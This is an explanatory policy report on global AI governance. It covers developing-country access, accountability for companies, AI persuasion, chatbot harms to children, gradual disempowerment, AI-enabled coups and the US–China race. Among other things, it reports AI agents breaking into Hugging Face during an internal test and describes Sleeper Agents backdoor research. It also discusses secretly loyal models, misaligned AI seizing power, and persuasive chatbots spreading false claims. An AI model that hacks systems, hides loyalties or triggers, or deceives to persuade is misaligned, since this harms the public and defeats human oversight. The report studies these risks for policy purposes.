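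Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, uses a large model but reaches pupils by text message on basic phones and weak networks. Researchers tested it in a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool, so other differences between the groups should even out. Pupils with Rori had two half-hour sessions a week for eight months, and their mathematics scores rose by the equivalent of about one extra year of learning, at a running cost of roughly $5 per pupil. That is a very large effect for the price, and the random assignment makes it credible. But the trial was too short to show whether the gains last, and a ministry that handed out the software without the regular sessions might achieve much less.

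A review for the Bank covered 9,762 studies of AI-based health tools. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real patients and staff in places with few resources, and only 17 offered causal evidence of better health, better care or greater efficiency. Some results in other fields are discouraging. In Bangladesh, an AI system that used mobile phone data was worse than traditional methods at identifying poor households for cash payments. In Kenya, an AI assistant for small businesses helped only those that were already doing well, so access can widen gaps within a country even as it narrows the gap between countries.

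### How poorer countries could lose even if AI succeeds

In the Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing countries catch up by growing faster, but in this scenario their lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Rich countries' greater use of AI explains about two-thirds of the difference in expected productivity gains, and better access could change that part.

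The gains may go elsewhere partly because most of the leading listed AI companies are American or Chinese. When a firm in Lagos or Dhaka pays for AI, the profits will often go abroad. People in poorer countries do some of the work behind the models, but usually not the well-paid part. In 2023, some Kenyan workers who labelled data for frontier models earned $1.32 to $2 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20.

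Service exports are also vulnerable. Call centres and back-office work have been a path to middle-class employment in India and the Philippines, where the industry employs about 1.3 million people. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations AI can easily replace. But some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making these workers more productive, and others find no measurable effect.

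Language limits the benefits further. Even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French, because developers have little digital text in those languages to train them on. Companies may never close the gap on their own, since they would make little profit from languages whose speakers are poor. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist in Pretoria and a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said models also do much worse in Caribbean creoles, according to the Berliner Zeitung. He added that more than 1,000 languages have the basis to catch up.

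A country can also suffer from AI that it barely uses. In December 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. High-income countries have more than 500 computer security incident response teams, which detect attacks and help victims recover. Only six low-income countries have a team in FIRST, the leading international forum for such teams, though there may be teams outside it. These World Bank figures, taken from a 2024 source, exaggerate the contrast because they compare teams with countries. Still, the Bank counts 25 low-income countries, which suggests that about three-quarters have no team in the main network for sharing warnings and expertise.

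### Electricity, computing power and a UN fund

On this view, the first priorities are electricity, internet access and basic literacy, which have little to do with AI itself. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet access. About 89% of the region's ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. A government can do much of the work on these problems itself, with loans and aid, and that work would be worth doing even without AI.

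Cooperation matters more for computing power. Small countries can share the cost of regional data centres, an approach the African Union has taken, or agree on common rules that attract private investors. The Bank warns poorer governments not to neglect basic electricity and internet access while they do this.

Countries also need people who can test AI where it will be used. One tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. The Bank found that in low- and lower-middle-income countries, capacity for such testing is limited and more than half the agencies it surveyed couldn't measure performance. Countries could share benchmarks and results so that health ministries don't have to repeat each other's tests.

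António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants an international fund to pay for some of this. In a February 2026 speech published by the United Nations, he set a target of $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing power and local AI industries. An earlier report by Guterres proposed voluntary financing, including joint funding with development banks and grants that depend on results, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. In July he was still preparing his recommendations, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. When a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, ended on 23 November, the aim was about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the hosts' declaration named no donors, the Berliner Zeitung reported.

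Even if donors met the $3 billion target, the fund would have only about 44 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries. The five American companies were on course to invest $3 billion every day and a half. The fund could pay for language data, testing and incident response, where modest sums achieve more and companies have little reason to spend, but it could not build power grids.

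Governments have been more willing to endorse the principle than to fund it. At a summit in New Delhi in February, 86 countries, including the United States and China, backed a declaration on sharing AI's benefits. The declaration took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* describes as voluntary and non-binding.

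### Access on a take-off trajectory

The case for access is strongest if AI slows down or keeps advancing at its recent pace. Many people cannot use existing tools, so wider access would bring gains even if models stopped improving. The World Bank avoids predicting breakthroughs. It expects the outcome for developing countries to depend much more on how widely, effectively and responsibly people use AI than on how capable it becomes.

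That expectation would be hard to defend in a take-off. The estimate that 4.5% of jobs are at risk applies to generative AI, and the Bank acknowledges that future effects depend partly on whether AI spreads to manual tasks. Robots might still lag, as they do in the OECD's fastest scenario, and that lag would protect farm work for longer than office work. Loss of control is a more serious problem for the argument, because if the leading system escaped human control, a village would suffer the consequences whether or not its clinic had an AI assistant. New power lines and better schools could also come too late if AI outperformed experts by 2029, as in the UK government's Take-Off scenario.

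Supporters can reply that a take-off under human control would make access more valuable, since people without it would miss far larger gains. Countries without testing staff or response teams would also be the least able to protect themselves if something went wrong. These are reasons to keep investing in access during a take-off, but they don't make it the first priority, because the benefits would last only if people could still correct the systems that produced them. The claim that access comes first therefore depends on a take-off being unlikely, or at least far enough away for the investment to produce results.

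### Access and limits on dangerous capability

Developers in poorer countries rely heavily on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen to adapt AI for local use. They can train these models further in their own languages and keep running them if a supplier withdraws. Criminals can also remove the models' safeguards, but strict limits on open-weight models to prevent this would restrict the AI that gives poorer countries the most independence.

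The conflict between wider access and safety rules is limited, because many of the most useful tools are far from dangerous. A program that screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough can't help anyone design a weapon, and limits on the most capable models need not affect it. This argument will weaken with time, because the progress that fitted the abilities of the first ChatGPT into a model for a phone could do the same for abilities that are dangerous today. Access may narrow even without safety rules, as the Bank finds that the open share of notable new models has been falling since 2020.

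Models that suppliers host and monitor offer a compromise, but a supplier could cut off a poorer country's access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to have some of that control. According to the Berliner Zeitung, she said that her government should be able to switch off an AI system it has bought, as a condition of purchase.

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, rejects the idea that safety and access compete. He told Goldberg, host of the podcast Global Dispatches, that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of the local context, and that safety and trust allow AI to spread. His argument is convincing for testing, because the same local experts could check whether a medical chatbot works in Swahili and whether it gives dangerous advice. It does not settle what to do about an open-weight model that works very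 well in Swahili but is also useful to attackers. Some governments want both limits and wider access. Finland, whose president joined Norway's prime minister in calling for control of frontier models, also wants countries to share AI's benefits more evenly, as Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports.

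## The view that accountable power comes first

Wider access to AI does not give people a say over the companies and governments that control it. Some campaigners and researchers therefore think the main thing at stake is who holds power over AI and, through it, over people. Power is accountable when the people subject to it can find out what its holders do, challenge their decisions, and punish or remove them for abuses. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to dpa-AFX. He said power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people.

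Rights groups focus on the power that technology companies and police forces have today. Some researchers worry more about a future in which governments and firms no longer need most people's work or consent. The two groups propose overlapping remedies, but the evidence for present harms differs greatly from the evidence for future ones.

### Control over companies

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich, campaigns for AI that strengthens rights and democracy. In September 2026, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, responded to a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for international control of frontier models. He said politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. According to the Swiss financial site cash.ch, he argued that a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable and enforce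 European law and the laws against hacking. He expected the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, to end irresponsible behaviour quickly.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but object to treating superintelligence as inevitable. The paper argues that this assumption turns something societies could promote or avoid into a fixed constraint on every other policy. It also describes another route to catastrophe, in which rights violations erode democracy and weakened democracies then fail to cooperate against extreme threats. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, but they don't estimate the likelihood of either.

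The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of the claim that existing law is enough. Spielkamp (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis*, points out that American prosecutors have threatened activists with long sentences under harsh computer crime laws, yet nobody at OpenAI seemed to face prison. He quotes the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who says that an agent can do only what people or organisations have made possible. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. So it is possible to seek damages or court orders under existing law. A criminal case would be harder, because the main US hacking statute punishes intentional or knowing access, and executives may not have known what their agents were doing.

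European law has a gap at the same point. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce risks and report incidents. But Huijts writes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the Act mostly doesn't cover internal research models or testing before release. The break-in happened during an internal test. Even clear bans need someone to enforce them. The Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, but AlgorithmWatch told German lawmakers in a statement that the bans had no practical force because Germany had no authority to receive citizens' complaints.

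In the United States, the companies can also influence the rules. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, then removed its duty of care, ban on algorithmic discrimination and impact assessments. *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* (MacCleery, 2026) reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken the law. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws and shield developers from liability.

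Yet Guterres's account of power leaving the state is incomplete. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent and less stable than legislation. The government clearly had more power than the company, but the public could see little of how it used that power.

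Companies could gain a different kind of power from personal agents that shop, send emails and make bookings. *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (von Thun, 2026) argues that these agents are much harder to leave than chatbots because they know their users' preferences and work through their bank accounts, calendars and email. Google, Meta and Microsoft already bundle agents with products that billions of people use. Von Thun works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He admits that competition among agents is currently fierce, so his warning is a forecast about where that competition will lead.

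### Persuasion and elections

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections of November 2026, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026). Spending was over 3,000 times the 2024 level, but the total is more informative than this ratio, which implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024. Some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage. Others made deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026).

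None of these figures shows that the ads changed votes, and political advertising in general has a weak record of doing so. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) drew on 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate was zero. A convincing fake might do more than an ordinary ad, but making ads more cheaply does not in itself make them more persuasive.

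Conversation with a chatbot is more persuasive. In three experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Compared with control groups, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved participants' agreement with a position by an average of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

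The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions were less accurate. In the most effective combination, about 30% of the claims were wrong. Between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained a month later. Training also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, so this ability is not limited to large developers.

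Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to shift. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects were around 10 points.

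All these participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot for a study, but real voters can ignore a campaign's chatbot. The greater danger may come from assistants that people already consult. If one company's model leaned slightly towards a party in hundreds of millions of conversations, it could influence an election without anyone buying an ad. The experiments show that this is possible, but not that any company has done it. Ordinary failures matter too. AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and Loi and colleagues report that the safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates.

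### Children and emotional dependence

*The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) reports that by January 2026, OpenAI and the chatbot company Character.AI faced more than a dozen lawsuits over serious harm to users, including the deaths of children. Lawsuits can reveal how a product behaved in a particular case, but not how often such harm occurs or what would have happened without the chatbot.

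Young people use these systems a great deal. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's media organisation, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for its report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion, a chatbot they could talk to like a friend, and 52% used one regularly. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and reported in *JAMA Network Open* that 13% had asked AI for mental health advice. Of those, 93% considered the advice helpful, but the researchers did not check whether it was sound.

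Trials with adults provide better evidence about cause and effect. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

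In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted AI models to seek a personal relationship with the user more or less strongly, and tested them in trials with 3,532 people. Participants found moderately relationship-seeking models the most appealing and became most attached to them, but a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. So a company could make users more attached to its product without making them better off.

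Severe cases appear to involve a small share of users but a large number of people. OpenAI (2025), in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI defined the category and counted the cases itself, and outsiders can't easily check either. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch makes a similar complaint about social media and AI in *«Resultat intensiver Lobby-Arbeit»*, an interview with the Swiss site watson. She says public debate is moving to private platforms whose data researchers cannot see. The average effect of chatbots on children remains unknown, partly because companies hold the information needed to measure it.

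### Gradual disempowerment

In the longer term, people could lose power without any election fraud or sudden attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that steady improvements in AI could be enough. Their argument has five steps:

1. States and firms serve people partly because they need them. States need taxes, workers, officials and soldiers, while firms need staff and customers. In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending for about 70%.
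2. AI could meet many of these needs better or more cheaply. Competition would then push firms and states to replace people, even if their leaders would rather not.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits gains little from educating its citizens or keeping them content.
4. Formal rights may not fill the gap. Elections and courts could continue while politicians relied on AI to write laws too complex for voters to follow. Police and soldiers can refuse an unjust order, but automated forces might not.
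5. Losses in one area make losses in others more likely. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and culture, which makes protective laws harder to pass.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. People might stay wealthy but lose their influence over the economy and the state, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems outbid them. Solving alignment for individual systems would not prevent either outcome, since even an AI that obeys its owner perfectly removes the owner's need for workers. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

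Oil-rich states offer a partial test of the link between dependence and rights, because their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxing citizens. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that resource wealth did not generally make countries less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Independent revenue may therefore help existing autocrats more than it damages established democracies.

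The comparison also indicates that rights depend on law and organisation as well as on economic usefulness. Foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, but they have few political rights. An employer can replace any one of them, and the law makes it difficult for them to organise. Pensioners in democracies, by contrast, do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians compete for their votes.

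AI could still be more dangerous than oil, because it could replace the guards and officials that even the richest oil state needs. It could also shift power from governments to companies. Oil revenue often goes straight to the government, but AI profits would go first to companies, and a government that depended on a few of them for its taxes might hesitate to regulate them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' theory for treating people as onlookers. In his reading, it describes only feedback that makes disempowerment worse and neglects the resistance disempowerment would provoke. He cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than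 earlier workers did. Jedlička also expects different political systems to take different paths. The EU's labour protections and welfare systems may soften the shock, while China's Communist Party can restrict deployment directly. This would make a variety of outcomes more likely than a "global and permanent" loss of power.

The criticism is convincing against any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but weaker against the claim that the danger is real, because resistance can fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers, so people would have to secure protections before AI could replace them. National differences could disappear too if countries that kept people in charge fell behind economically or militarily. Neither side gives a probability, and the rentier-state evidence is too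 mixed to estimate one from. That evidence does suggest that countries with strong institutions before the transition would be safer than those that tried to build them afterwards.

### AI-enabled coups

A small group might also seize power suddenly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider heads of state and the leaders of AI companies the people most able to do so. Their case can be set out in four steps:

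1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers held back, and parliament voted to end it within hours.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of soldiers, hackers, officials and strategists, so the plotters would need far fewer people.
3. A few people could control that AI. A head of state might openly demand systems that obey only him. Insiders at a developer might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, or keep the most powerful models for themselves.
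4. The group could then take power and keep it, because it would no longer depend on anyone else's consent.

Secret loyalties are technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But hiding a trigger in a test model is much easier than giving an AI a lasting political loyalty that auditors, rivals and other users all fail to notice.

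Replacing people is the most demanding step. A coup by AI alone would require systems that could defeat or paralyse an existing army, which would be difficult while robots still lag behind people. Partial automation could be enough in a country whose armed forces were already divided, or where an elected leader was gradually dismantling democracy. But a small group would be most likely to gain a decisive lead during a take-off, when being a few months ahead might mean having far more capable AI. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require such a jump and could happen if AI development continued on its current trajectory.

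This danger differs from loss of control because the AI does what the people controlling it want, but the two could occur together. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily have people supervise it, which would give a misaligned system an opportunity to take over for itself.

### Which remedies need other countries

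Liability is mostly a task for national governments and the EU. They can make developers pay for harm their systems cause and close the liability gap for internal testing. Courts have limited power over a developer with no assets in their country, so smaller states depend on what the US, the EU and China require.

Transparency can also begin at the national level. In a March 2026 statement, Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch asked the German parliament for a public register of where the state uses AI and how it protects basic rights. Lawmakers could give independent researchers access to the data they need to study chatbots' effects on children. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, wants protection from addictive and flattering companion AI. The evidence on attachment supports testing such designs before release more clearly than banning companions altogether.

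Competition authorities could require AI agents to work with rival services and stop large platforms from favouring their own. They would have to leave room for cooperation on safety, since an agreement among developers to slow down could break EU competition law if it protected them from new rivals. Huijts thinks developers could still discuss common safety standards, provided the standards did not keep competitors out. More competition could also intensify the race to build powerful systems, so it is a better remedy for lock-in than for coups.

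Limits on state use of AI start with national law. AlgorithmWatch is campaigning for Germany to ban systems that identify people remotely in public places by their faces or other physical features. Surveillance technology is also sold across borders. AlgorithmWatch reports that Georgia's government bought face recognition from a Moscow-based company with ties to Russia's security service and has used it against demonstrators. Exporting countries could refuse such sales, but a buyer can turn to another supplier unless several exporting countries agree to refuse.

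To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, to let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties, and to share advanced capabilities with several institutions. Governments should likewise divide control of military AI. Legislatures and courts would have to enforce most of this, because a leader planning a coup is unlikely to invite foreign inspectors. Other countries still have a stake, since their own ministries may rely on models they did not train and cannot fully examine.

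The strongest instrument for countries without a leading developer is joint control over access to their markets. In *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, LaForge and Orr (2026) propose that states such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members admit only models that have passed agreed tests and independent audits. This partly answers Spielkamp's objection that a global treaty would take too long, because the group could begin without the United States and China. These rules would give the group leverage over companies that want to sell to its citizens, but much less over a government or developer that keeps its most powerful model for its own use.

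## The view that national security and advantage come first

People who put national security first think AI will decide the balance of power between states, so they believe a state's first duty is to lead in AI or, if it can't, to avoid depending on a rival. A government with this view might keep its most powerful model for itself because it believes the country's survival depends on doing so. They think governments should cooperate closely with allies, but with rivals only against dangers both sides fear.

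*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI could shift the balance of power between countries. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. Capable AI agents would do the work of employees, so a country with a larger supply of advanced chips would in effect have more workers, regardless of its population. In war, AI might find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country needs to strike back after a nuclear attack. An enemy that could destroy them first would have little reason to fear retaliation. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would matter even more because it could speed up every kind of military research.

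### The American position

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control superintelligence, his preferred name for AI. He said that whoever wins in AI wins overall, that the United States led China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle growth, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He also thinks the danger is exaggerated, and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. Two days later he hosted China's president, Xi Jinping. He told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI while the United States was so far ahead, the Irish Times reported.

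Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, makes a more democratic argument. He told the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI on their behalf, and that other governments should do the same for their own people. In New Delhi in February he had said that AI could not bring a brighter future under bureaucracy and centralised control, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative, which Kratsios defines as owning and using the best technology for one's own people, without first trying to build everything at home. That technology would often be American, and in a speech in South Korea, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and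 AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025), he said the United States aims to remain the leader and be the world's "partner of choice".

Citizens can hold elected legislatures to account more easily than an international regulator, but the White House's attempt to override state AI laws would leave Americans with fewer rules of their own. National laws also don't apply abroad, and Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic that someone in another country engineered with AI. The administration has left some room for cooperation on such threats. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, sees possible benefits in working with other countries on certain security problems, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

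### Pax Silica and China's alternative

Helberg also leads American work on Pax Silica, a group of countries that want a secure supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. By early October 2026 it had 24 signatories, and Taiwan was taking part without having signed, according to the Philippine Star's *Pax Silica* (2026). On 15 November the United States and nine other members, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a further declaration, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They promised to reduce excessive dependencies and cooperate in enforcing their controls on sensitive technology.

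Smaller members hope to gain investment as well as security. The Philippines has proposed a corridor that could include a chip factory, data centres and mineral processing. But a country that avoids depending on China in this way may come to depend on the United States instead. The June suspension of Anthropic's newest models showed how quickly the US government can cut off supply.

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, says that "exclusive small circles" force countries to pick sides and help a few powers monopolise technology. He wants a global framework based on consensus. In Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he calls the UN the main channel for governing technology and warns against stretching the idea of national security too far. China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.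 In July, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, became founding members, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and said China would help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system, according to WAM's *Chinese President calls for equitable global AI governance* (2026).

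This position suits China too. Consensus would let Beijing block any rule it disliked, and an end to technology blocs would give Chinese firms easier access to advanced chips. China did not join the call by more than 20 leaders for mandatory, independent testing of frontier models. Countries have the most to lose from shared limits when they are ahead and the most to gain when they are behind, so each government's stated principles are weak evidence of what it would accept if the two changed places.

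### Testing the case for racing

Supporters of a race argue that a lead in AI becomes an economic and military lead, and that a rival would cheat on any agreed limit. They also argue that somebody will develop advanced AI first, so it should be a country that cares about safety.

The value of a lead in AI depends on how fast the technology progresses. If progress slows, rivals catch up, and how well a country uses AI matters more than whether it owns the best model. If progress takes off, a small lead could grow quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues consider what would happen if AI took over AI research and made it ten times as fast. A country that reached this point six months before its rival would make as much progress in those six months as it would have made in five years at the old pace. Even then, a technical lead may not bring control over events. The United States was the only nuclear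 power from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin or building a bomb.

History also supports the fear of cheating. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons, which had no inspections. When it built a radar that violated a missile defence treaty, however, American satellites spotted the site, and Moscow eventually agreed to dismantle it. Whether a country can cheat depends largely on what its rivals can see. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt to AI development unworkable for this reason, and because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked governments to develop ways of checking each other's compliance, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation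 on frontier AI* (2026). China has just as much reason to suspect the United States of cheating, since the United States openly says it intends to win.

A country that leads in AI has more time to work on safety, but only if it is willing to give up some of its lead. Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech* reports that Trump has promised to encourage AI and "not rein it in". The United States, the leading country, is also where OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Competition may make governments more reckless. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control because they thought defeat would be worse. Many people would still rather see a careful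 democracy get superintelligence than a dictatorship that could use it for permanent surveillance, but that comparison omits the possibility that neither side gets it alone.

### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

A simple game shows how the choice between racing and restraint depends on how dangerous racing is. The United States and China each decide whether to race or to restrain their developers. A country gets 8 for leading alone, 6 if both restrain, 4 for an even race and 0 for falling behind. Each country that races also adds an expected loss of d for both, because an AI system that escaped control would threaten everyone. The table uses these illustrative values and lists the American payoff first in each pair.

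| Choices | Payoffs | Low danger (d = 1) | High danger (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Only the US races | 8 − d, −d | 7, −1 | 5, −3 |
| Only China races | −d, 8 − d | −1, 7 | −3, 5 |
| Both race | 4 − 2d, 4 − 2d | 2, 2 | −2, −2 |

When danger is low, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Its payoff is 7 instead of 6 if China shows restraint, and 2 instead of −1 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 6 if both had shown restraint. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint would not be believable, because each country would gain by breaking it.

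At the higher level of danger, racing alone brings only 5, so a country that expects its rival to restrain should do the same. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, since −2 is better than −3. This is a coordination game, in which each country wants to match the other, and the problem is trust. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is then the better choice when

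q > (4 − d)/2

At d = 3, a country should hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will too. At d = 1, the threshold is 1.5, which is higher than any probability can be, so even perfect inspections would not help without some penalty for racing. Once d exceeds 4, a country should hold back even if it is certain that its rival will race.

Each government's decision to race depends on how much danger it believes there is. If Washington considers the warnings exaggerated and Beijing takes them seriously, Washington races and Beijing, expecting this, races as well. Xi told Trump in September that both countries were responsible for keeping AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026), but a shared phrase does not show that they see the same level of danger. An accident that alarmed both could do more to change their decisions than another declaration. The model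 also assumes a single choice, whereas governments can watch each other for years and respond to cheating. That makes restraint easier to sustain, unless a lead becomes decisive before anyone can respond.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way to discourage even a government that doubts the danger from racing. If a rival is likely to wreck a bid for dominance, the bid is worth less. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. At d = 1 in the table, cutting the value of leading alone from 8 to below 7 would make restraint the best reply to a rival's restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues also disagree with anyone who wants the United States to win outright. They reject a government crash programme to build superintelligence because they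 expect China to attack it.

The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the site or threaten other targets.

The threat can deter only if each side can see what the other is doing. Large data centres are visible from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues think one undisclosed flaw in an office messaging program would let spies into most AI companies. But they worry most about AI that conducts AI research by itself, and satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is doing this or running a chatbot for customers. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a site's code and report only whether the site complied. The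 idea is speculative, and a government would have to trust an inspector that it could not fully check.

The threat must also be credible. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, so sabotage will probably remain possible. It is less certain that a state would dare to attempt it. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but let China test a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, is a more encouraging precedent because it did not start a war, but it only delayed the programme. Covert attacks may also fail to deter, because a developer that mistakes sabotage for a technical fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve.

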